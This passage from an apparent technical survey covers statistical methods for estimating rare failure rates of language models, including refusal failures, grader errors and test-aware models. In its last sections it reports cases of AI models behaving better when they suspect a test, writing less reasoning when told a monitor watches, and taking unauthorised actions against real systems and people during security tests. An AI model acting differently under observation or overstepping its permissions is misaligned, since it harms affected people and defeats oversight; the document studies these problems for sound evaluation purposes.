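To check estimates of much lower rates, researchers need events whose true probability they can calculate another way. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues used events such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For each text, they added up the probabilities the model gave the token at each step, up to its first appearance. Averaging these totals over about a million ordinary texts gave the true rate to within about 1%, even for events with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

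Their method trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. Training rewards the proposal for getting closer to the event and penalizes it for moving away from the tested model, with the strength of the penalty set by the effective sample size. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways to produce the event, and the estimates were far too low. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this one does not need examples of the event to start with, which matters when direct sampling would never produce any.

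The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. They repeated each estimate and reported the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude. After training, with 128 samples per estimate, this error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude for the 60 GPT-2 events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. So for a typical event in this range, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

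The table shows how many samples it took on GPT-2 for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten. The last column is the saving in computing time once training is included.

| Event | True rate | Direct samples | Importance samples | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | about 950-fold |
| Three tokens in order, rarest case | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
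| Three tokens in any order, rarest case | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three tokens in order, commonest case | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | none (59 times the cost) |

The number of direct samples needed follows the rule of three, because a single hit is enough to put the estimate within a factor of ten. Training a proposal makes sense only when direct sampling would take very many trials. For single-token events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving exceeded 800-fold at every level of accuracy tested, with training included. The saving was much smaller for combinations of tokens, probably because such events can happen in many more ways. The larger model, Gemma-2, also needed more samples than GPT-2 on ten-token texts (about 1,400 compared with about 350).

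The choice of error measure can hide under-coverage. For one token with a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, Yang and colleagues found that the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, the worst of any event in that comparison. Yet the same event showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling when judged by mean squared relative error, a standard measure. On that measure, an estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100%, even if it is a million times too small. Underestimates are the dangerous mistakes in a safety test, so measuring error in orders of magnitude is more informative.

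None of these events is a failure to refuse, though a text that a simple classifier scores as profane comes closest. Training a proposal for harmful answers would require a signal that rises as the model gets closer to giving one. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the signal on a step that the failure requires. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless cases, but one that ignores some ways of failing leads the proposal to sample too few of those failures. In a small experiment, they trained a proposal to produce one token and used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew both when other tokens also counted as the event and when the event required additional tokens.

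The results of Re and colleagues also suggest that token events are unusually easy to measure. Their technique improves existing estimates by using the probabilities of tokens that the model could have chosen but did not. When they counted particular word sequences in GPT-2's output, half of the sequences they could measure reliably needed at most 1.3% of the computing that direct sampling would take. For an event defined by a readability score for the whole text, adding their technique to an existing rare-event method reduced the variance by a median of only 12%. A grader's judgment of harm also depends on the whole answer, so the improvement for refusals may be closer to this smaller one.

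### Changing the prompts instead of the model

Kim and colleagues' study, named after "five nines" (99.999%) reliability, applies importance sampling to prompts rather than answers. They used templates for school mathematics problems, each with slots for names and numbers that gave about 100,000 versions, and measured how often a model got a randomly chosen version wrong.

Errors were concentrated on a few values. In one template, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. To exploit this pattern, the researchers sampled versions at random, shifted the sampling towards the values in the versions the model got wrong, and repeated the process ten times. The weight of each version is its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new distribution. The tester knows both, so the method needs no token probabilities, and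 the researchers could use it on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model. They also drew 10% to 50% of the final sample uniformly, which kept every weight at or below ten.

The largest saving, 156-fold, was exceptional. With 10% uniform sampling and the most favourable definition of an error, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was about 4.6-fold, and in one case there was none.

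Kim and colleagues took between 4 and 24 answers to each version and counted an error only if the majority vote was wrong. This filters out occasional mistakes and leaves the versions that a model consistently gets wrong. That definition would not suit a refusal test, where even one harmful answer in 16 is a failure. The 156-fold saving came with 16 answers per vote, and with four the saving was only 1.06-fold. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective without voting.

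Most of the measured error rates were also well above the one in 100,000 (0.001%) that five nines allows. On one template, the rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Where a model made no errors in a million samples, the reported figure was an ordinary exact upper bound of 0.00053% on its error rate.

They checked their 99% intervals by repeating each test 100 times and comparing the results with a reference value from a billion resampled results. They reported only sample sizes at which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the reference value. The check shows that the intervals can work, but a tester with one sample and no reference value could not tell whether a particular interval is reliable.

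A refusal test could use the same approach if its prompts came from templates, for example with slots for the sender, the pretext and the wording of a malicious email. The result would apply only to prompts that the templates can generate.

### Who can use the method

To calculate an answer's weight, a tester needs its probability under both the tested model and the proposal. Developers can compute both probabilities, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, each importance sample took only 10% to 14% more time than a direct one, not counting training.

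Building the proposal usually also requires the model's weights, because both Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues alter the model's internals. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. A customer who receives only finished text from a commercial service has neither, and can use only direct trials or proposals over prompts.

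The probabilities also have to match those of the system in use. If a service excludes the least probable tokens, any answer containing one of them should have a weight of zero. A tester who used the model's full distribution would count failures that the service cannot produce, and would also misweight the remaining answers. If a separate filter blocks some answers, the tester can apply the same filter to answers sampled from the proposal and count only the failures that get through.

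## Reaching rare failures in stages or by extrapolation between models

Importance sampling reaches rare failures in one step, by drawing answers from an altered model that fails often. A tester can instead start from ordinary samples and move towards failure in stages. Physicists and structural engineers developed the methods for this, which they call *multilevel splitting*, *subset simulation* or *sequential Monte Carlo*.

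### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Multilevel splitting needs a score s that rises as a sample gets closer to failure. The tester sets a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which marks failure. A sample above one threshold is also above all the lower ones, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

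If each factor is one tenth, six of them give a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. A probability of one tenth is easy to estimate, provided the tester can obtain samples that already lie above the previous threshold. One round of the method produces them:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random, send each to the model and score the results.
2. Set the threshold at the 100th-highest score and discard the 900 prompts below it.
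3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Change each of the 900 copies slightly at random. If the new version scores below the threshold, go back to the old one.

The next round repeats steps 2 to 4 with a higher threshold. Without step 4, the set would contain only 100 different prompts, and no score could exceed the highest among them. The random changes must also follow a rule that keeps the surviving prompts in their original proportions, or the product would apply to a different collection of prompts.

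Six stages take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 model runs. If the samples in each stage were independent, each stage would add 0.9/100 = 0.009 to the squared relative error, giving a relative error of about 23% for the final estimate. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million trials to be as precise. A failure ten times rarer would require one more stage, compared with ten times as many trials under direct sampling. Real errors are larger because copies of the same survivor remain similar.

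The steps in an agent's episode can serve as the levels. For the email assistant, these might be opening the malicious email, searching for the login code, drafting a message that contains it, and sending the message. The tester saves the state of every run that reaches a level, then starts new runs from those states. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this version, which estimates the leak rate by multiplying the shares of runs that reach each next level. If each share is 10%, the estimated leak rate is 0.01%, which is the assistant's target. But if the assistant sometimes leaks the code in a single unexpected step, the stages do not help find that leak, and most tests will underestimate the leak rate.

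### Finding a score that rises before failure

The method needs a graded score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. With a yes-or-no verdict, if none of the first 1,000 answers is a failure, they all score zero, so there is no highest-scoring 10% to keep.

The ideal score would be the probability that an answer will end in failure, given the text so far. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first word this probability is the failure rate, so calculating the score means solving the original problem. Even GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. A tester could train another model to predict the score, but ordinary sampling would supply only one failure for training in every 1/p answers.

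*SCARCE* (2026), which covers policy violations by language models among other failures, identifies the hand-designed score as the bottleneck of the classical method. It replaces that score with a learned measure of how close a sample is to the failure region. Learning this measure still requires data that show where the failures are.

Graders that give partial marks for harmfulness are another option, but most refusals tie at the lowest mark. Eshra and colleagues warn that such ties can bias the estimate at each stage. A usable score would have to distinguish firm refusals from hesitant ones, for instance by the probability of the tokens that begin a harmful answer.

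### Varying the prompts of a closed model

Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, applies the stages to prompts. It needs only the model's answers, so a customer can use it on a closed commercial model. Each prompt starts as a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 tokens from a smaller open model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt. The open models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts, while the commercial models' default sampling made their answers random too.

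The behaviours tested were very long answers and endless repetition, both of which waste computing. Length is a convenient score because it rises steadily. The stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with 6,000 tokens as the limit, were:

| Stage | Threshold in tokens | Share of answers that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,022 | 10% |
| 3 | 2,243 | 10% |
| 4 | 6,000 | 23.3% |

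The product is 0.0233%, based on 3,700 answers. That many direct trials would have produced fewer than one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated rate of answers over 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, based on 1,900 answers.

In four settings where Eshra and colleagues could compare the method with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. The results also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. When they changed the small model that supplied the vocabulary, the rate of repetitive answers from Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. A refusal test would need a score for harm and a set of prompts that resembles real requests.

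### Extrapolating from internal activity

Some events have a natural score for how close they are to happening. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on very small models, the event was a chosen token becoming the model's top choice after a random prompt. The score can be the chosen token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. This difference is negative until the event happens, and it rises smoothly towards zero as the event gets closer.

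Besides importance sampling, Wu and Hilton tried *activation extrapolation*, which estimates an event's probability without having to observe the event. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to that activity, and calculates how much of the distribution lies where the event would occur. The simplest version fits a normal curve to the margin, and its estimates were barely better than the best constant guess.

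The better version splits the activity just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the chosen token and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n prompts yield n² synthetic samples. About 65,000 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

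Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but ARC, the research group that did the work, is still interested in extrapolation because it can work even when nobody can find a failing input. Splitting and importance sampling both have to find failing samples.

Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's internal activity in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). This activity is a list of numbers, so a program can vary it in small steps, which is hard to do with text. Their method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activity on ordinary prompts, then raises the threshold on the margin stage by stage. The random element is again the prompt, and the tester needs access to the model's internals.

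The comparison used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which has three very small models. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. The method that recombines parts avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting came closer to the true rates on average, though its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting also had the lower error on a logarithmic scale for all three models, but the recombining method did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily. A tester more worried about false reassurance than false alarms might therefore prefer the recombining method, even though it is less accurate overall.

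The estimates describe the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one, and some of the activity the method finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu present the method as a diagnostic and say it cannot certify safety. The lowest true rates are also uncertain, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to only about four events in the 4.3 billion reference samples.

### Copying promising partial answers

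A *weighted ensemble* generates answers to one fixed prompt in stages. Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted the method from molecular simulation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026). The tested model writes every token, so testers don't need to build a proposal model. The method pauses the answers at intervals, groups similar ones, and continues about the same number from each group.

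Suppose 1,000 answers each start with a weight of 1/1,000. At the first pause, 990 have begun to refuse and 10 have not. The method draws 500 continuations from each group and divides the group's total weight equally among them. Each continuation of a non-refusal then has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If 50 of these end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. Direct sampling would have continued each answer once, including only ten non-refusals, and produced about one failure.

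Copying never changes a group's total weight, so the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated tests is the true failure rate, whatever grouping the tester chooses. But a poor grouping can make the estimate much less precise. A harmfulness score is not very informative when the model has written only the first few words of an answer, so Liu and colleagues group early text by the model's internal activity and switch to the score later.

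The new method was tested on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, to estimate how often the model would continue one opening with a toxic story. Direct sampling produced 13 toxic stories in about a million, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table covers 40 runs of the new method, each using 14,336 samples. The last column shows how many direct samples one sample from the new method was equivalent to.

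| Grouping | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Worth in direct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity, then score (best version) | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

Even the best version of the method only halved the number of samples, and the spread of its estimates was larger than the rate it was estimating. With the score alone, the method did worse than direct sampling.

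Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. Here the comparison with direct sampling depends on how rare the failures are. The last column comes from the standard-error formula, and both spreads are percentages of the failure rate.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Spread, weighted ensemble | Spread expected from 1,024 direct trials |
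|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 20% | 16% |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 20% | 19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 27% | 62% |

The method appears to help only with the rarest of the three. Five runs give a rough measure of spread. No refusal in the table has a failure rate near 0.01%.

A tester who later widens the definition of a failure can still use the same samples. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that stories counted as toxic about six times as often. Estimates that reused samples from the better groupings were off by 1% to 2%. Estimates from two methods that sample from a proposal distribution were off by about 60%, because their proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower set of stories.

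Grouping by internal activity requires an open model or the developer's access. Using only the score requires neither, but the tester must still be able to pause an answer and continue it several times from the same point.

### Rewriting the ends of whole answers

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) describes another way to find rare answers without changing the prompt. The method cuts a finished answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then either keeps the new answer or returns to the old one. It usually keeps a new answer that scores closer to the rare event, and less often keeps one that scores further away. Repeating this many times produces a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before.

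The chain weights answers by a known factor, e^(b·s), where s is the score and b sets how strongly the chain is weighted towards high scores. Dorman and colleagues ran chains at ten strengths in each direction and combined the results with a formula that removes the weighting. The method needs only text from the model, as long as the service can continue an answer from a chosen point.

They studied an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would produce text that is very hard to read. The chains and the direct sampling they were compared with each used about 400 million tokens, enough for about four million complete stories. The chains found stories with scores far beyond any from direct sampling, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. For the rarest scores, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly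 100%, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

Dorman and colleagues had no independent figures for the rarest scores. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose rates they could calculate, such as the appearance of a particular token. It was accurate for moderately rare events but detected none with rates below about 10⁻⁵. The researchers attribute this to the method's small steps, since rewriting an ending rarely produces a completely different way for the event to happen.

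The test allowed 1.38 times as much computation as Yang and colleagues' own method used, including that method's training on 38,400 answers. Dorman and colleagues generated about eight million answers in their experiment, so longer chains might have reached rarer events. They say their method needs a substitute score that varies smoothly when a property is zero in almost every answer, as harm is in a well-trained model.

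### Extending a trend between two models

A tester who has no such score can create intermediate levels by changing the model instead. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mix the tested model with a less safe version of it. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. At every token, the mixture combines the two models' scores:

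mixed score = α · (tested model's score) + (1 − α) · (less safe model's score)

The less safe model is at α = 0 and the tested model is at α = 1. In between, failures are common enough to count. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extended it to α = 1.

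For example, if a prompt fails 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. The forecast for the tested model is then 0.001%. The forecast is sensitive to errors in the measured rates. If the rate at α = 0.7 were really 2%, the forecast would be 0.016%, or 16 times higher. Using more points reduces this problem.

The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply. It then raises α again, sampling up to 100 answers per step, until none comply. Only the answers are random, and the grader's verdict can be a yes or no. The tester needs the token scores of both models.

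A simple case shows why the line might be straight. Suppose a single token with only two options decides whether the model complies. The logarithm of the odds of complying is then exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, the odds are almost equal to the probability, so the logarithm of the probability is nearly linear too. Longer answers with many ways to comply need not follow this pattern.

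Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row. They drew 100,000 answers to each request and divided the requests into those where the refusal failed at least once and those where it never did. They scored the forecasts by the probability that a random request from the first group gets a higher forecast than a random one from the second. The method scored as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, although that comparison used the abliterated model as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

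The factor of 30 applies only to sorting the requests. If every forecast were 1,000 times too high, the order of the requests and the result would be the same. The published example plots compare individual forecasts with measured rates, but the main result does not show how accurate the forecasts are. The groups are also imperfect, because some requests with no failure in 100,000 answers may still fail occasionally.

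Importance sampling and weighted ensembles give estimates that are correct on average if the sampling can reach every failure. Extrapolating from an empirical trend has no such guarantee. If the relationship between the two models is not linear, the estimate will be biased, and more samples will make it more precise without removing the bias.

Some bends would make the forecast too low. Suppose the request in the example can also lead to a failure in a second way, which happens 0.01% of the time at every value of α because safety training did nothing to prevent it. This adds almost nothing to the measured rates of 10% and 1%, so the forecast stays at about 0.001%. The true rate is 0.011%, 11 times the forecast and just above the email assistant's target.

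Sorting is still useful for planning a test, since a tester with thousands of prompts could use the forecasts to choose which ones to put through a long series of direct trials. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the same procedure to any test with a pass-or-fail result, including an automated attack over several turns of conversation.

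## Grading errors and models that recognise a test

Every method for measuring a failure rate depends on the grader. A grader can miss a real failure or flag an answer that is not a failure. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures it flags. Its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of non-failures it flags.

### How grading errors change the count

When a grader misses failures at random, the tester sees them at a rate of sp instead of p. A clean run of n trials puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on sp, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

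3/(sn)

With a grader that catches 80% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the email assistant needs 37,260 clean trials instead of 29,808. These figures assume that the grader is equally likely to catch any failure. If it never flags one type of failure, a clean run puts no limit on how often that type occurs.

False alarms can make a low target rate impossible to show. Suppose the false-alarm rate f is 0.1% and the model never fails. In 30,000 trials the grader would flag about 30 answers, and the chance that it flags none is about one in ten trillion. A model at the target rate of 0.01% would add only about three real failures, which is less than the chance variation in the number of false alarms. To give a model with no real failures a 95% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a flag, f would have to be below about one in 580,000.

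Testers can correct a measured rate for known grading errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a 1978 formula for imperfect screening tests. Applied to failures, it is

p̂ = (share of answers flagged − f) / (s − f)

With s = 80% and f = 0.1%, the uncorrected count overstates failure rates below about 0.5% and understates higher ones. Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from answers that people have also labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both those estimates and the test.

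The correction is much less useful for rare failures, because the tester has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Even with unlimited trials and a grader that misses nothing, estimating the failure rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 385,000 human-labelled refusals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that small sets of human labels make corrected estimates and their intervals unstable. Having a person read the 30 flagged answers takes far less work.

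### How well graders detect compliance

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The model had received 100 harmful requests, each written in nine styles of attack, such as a fictional setting. All the graders followed the same written rules and sorted the answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders.

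Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the reference grader and labelled 152 answers as compliance. The table shows how many of those 152 each of the four other graders also labelled as compliance. The last two columns treat the reference labels as correct.

| Grader | Compliant answers found | Sensitivity | Clean-run bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 152 | 5% | 57/n |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14 of 152 | 9% | 33/n |
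| Qwen3-8B | 53 of 152 | 35% | 8.6/n |
| gpt-oss-20b | 151 of 152 | 99% | 3.0/n |

The first three graders labelled most of the answers they missed as evasions. The rules described evasion partly by surface features such as fiction and disclaimers, which a harmful answer inside a story also has. On a second set of 900 answers, from a different model, the Llama grader found no compliance but still agreed with the reference on 78% of them, because most were clear refusals. Overall agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a grader that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

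The reference grader probably missed some compliance too. Human annotators rated a sample of the first set, and their labels implied a compliance rate of 27.1%, compared with the reference grader's 16.5% on the same answers.

False alarms can be just as common. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 answers to be harmful, although an automatic grader built for the StrongREJECT benchmark had flagged them all. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.) Some of the answers came from an attack that tries each request up to 10,000 times, which gives even a fairly accurate grader many chances to be wrong.

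Angell and colleagues used the same grader, with a similar cut-off, in their repeated-sampling experiment. Their counts may therefore be too high, although false alarms may be less common for answers to plain requests than for the garbled answers that some attacks produce.

Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of the labelled answers. They would probably do better in an ordinary test, because one grader had already misjudged every harmless answer in this sample.

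A grader's sensitivity also depends on how the tested model writes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as a different answer style, raised safety graders' miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. A grader that catches 80% of failures in one style might therefore catch only 56% in another, which would raise the clean-run bound to 5.4/n.

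### A workable audit procedure

A test for a low target rate can combine automatic grading with human review:

1. Run an automatic grader on every trial, and set it to flag doubtful answers as well as clear failures.
2. Have people review every flagged answer, and count only the failures they confirm.
3. Have people review a random sample of the answers that the grader passed.
4. Mix known failures into the answers, measure what share the whole process catches, and use a cautious estimate of that share in the bound.

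If the reviewers reject all 30 flags in the earlier example, the run is clean. Setting the automatic grader to flag more answers raises its sensitivity, and the only drawback is more reading for the reviewers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would read about 300 of the 30,000 answers. But reviewers also make mistakes. If the grader catches 80% of failures and the reviewers confirm 95% of those, the whole process catches 76%.

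The measured sensitivity is itself uncertain. One simple way to allow for this is to split the 5% allowance for error in half. The tester computes a lower limit s_L for the sensitivity at 97.5% confidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

ln(1/0.025) / (s_L · n) ≈ 3.69 / (s_L · n)

The table assumes that the process catches 80% of the known failures.

| Known failures | Caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Bound | Clean trials for the email assistant |
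|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% | 6.5/n | 65,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 66% | 5.6/n | 55,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% | 5.0/n | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% | 4.8/n | 47,000 |

Going from 20 known failures to 200 saves about 15,000 trials, and going from 200 to 1,000 saves only a few thousand more.

A model that rarely fails produces few known failures for testing the grader, so the tester has to get them from an older version of the model, an altered copy or a human writer. These examples should match the tested model's style as closely as possible. They should also include every type of failure the claim covers, because a grader that catches 80% of failures on average could still miss every failure of one type.

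The random audit of passed answers can expose a poor grader but cannot confirm a low failure rate. Even if reviewers find no failures in a sample of 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among passed answers is 0.3%, which is 30 times the email assistant's target. But of the answers that the Llama grader passed in Bin Safi's first set, the reference grader labelled 16% as compliance. A random audit of 20 passed answers would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of these.

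The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used parts of this procedure to look for cheating in its own tests of AI agents. Its staff revised an automatic monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating they had found by hand. They treated the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds.

An audit also needs a complete list of trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The scan and review found the four known incidents again and no others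 as severe. Even if the four were independent, finding all four shows with 95% confidence only that their sensitivity is above 47%.

Grading is easier when the failure is an action. For example, a program can search every message the email assistant sends for the login code. This search would raise almost no false alarms, but it would miss a code spelled out in words.

### Partial compliance and borderline answers

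Graders and reviewers need a written rule for answers that fall between a clear refusal and full help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level scale and counted the top three levels as harmful. The lowest of those three covered answers that gave some relevant information but with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. Instructions that would not work in practice could also count as harmful, because the labels measured whether the model was willing to comply. Angell and colleagues, by contrast, did not count an answer that scored 0.5 out of 1 as harmful.

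A stricter grading rule counts every failure that a looser one counts, as well as others, so it can only raise the measured failure rate. A clean run under the stricter rule also supports the claim under the looser one, but fewer models will achieve it.

Bin Safi measured the effect of settling the labelling rules after labelling had begun. Some answers gave the protective opposite of what was requested, such as explaining how to protect card data when asked how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two further decisions, this raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share labelled as compliance barely changed, because all three decisions were about whether to count an answer as a refusal or an evasion.

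Deciding how to grade borderline cases during a clean-run test makes it easier for a bad model to pass. If a model fails at exactly the target rate and the tester excuses half of its failures as borderline after reading them, the model's chance of passing rises from 5% to 22%.

### Models that suspect a test

Even with a perfect grader, a test can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure doesn't measure refusals, and a model could consider the possibility every time and still act as it would in use.

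There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when told they are being monitored or tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a quick experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

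The experiment used one obvious cue and did not measure refusals. If a similar fivefold effect applied to the email assistant, a failure rate of 0.01% in the test would mean 0.05% in use. The chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts would then be about 5% instead of 1%.

Developers publish more about how often models suspect a test than about how that suspicion changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

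A model may also behave worse if it believes nothing in a test is real. In an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

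Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

### Why more trials do not remove the bias

More trials do not bring the failure rate in the test closer to the rate in use, because every trial has the same bias. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in use but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises every trial as a test. A test of 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, and a test of 300,000 gives 0.001%. Both bounds are wrong, and the one from the larger test is further from the true rate of 1%.

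If the model suspects a test in 96% of trials, only the other 4% provide evidence about its behaviour in use. A clean run of 30,000 then contains about 1,200 useful trials, which put an upper bound of 0.25% on the failure rate, 25 times the email assistant's target. Showing that the model meets the target would take about 745,000 trials. This assumes that the useful trials resemble real use and that the tester can tell when the model suspects a test. As cheema points out, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

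Kaur notes that if a model recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout, all the trials depend on that single decision, which limits the evidence the test can provide. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of recognising the test and refusing every request. It then has at least a 20% chance of a clean run, however long the test is. A clean run can therefore lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of five at most.

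Testers can try to measure the bias by running the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unusually tidy mailbox. They can also compare artificial requests with ones based on real sessions. When failures are rare, these comparisons take tens of thousands of trials for each version. Borderline requests, on which the model fails often, are more practical, but testers then have to assume that the effect is similar for firm refusals.

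### When the deployed system differs from the tested one

A test result applies only to the system tested, which may differ from the one in use. In the security tests that led to both sets of incidents, the models ran without the safeguards included in the released versions. Anthropic describes this as standard for such tests. If a safeguard only blocks harmful actions, leaving it out makes the test stricter, so a clean run still supports a claim about the protected system. But a clean run with the safeguard on doesn't support a claim about the model when customers use it without that safeguard.

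| Difference | How it can mislead | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Other instructions can make the model refuse less often | Test with the exact text in use and with a sample of customers' own instructions |
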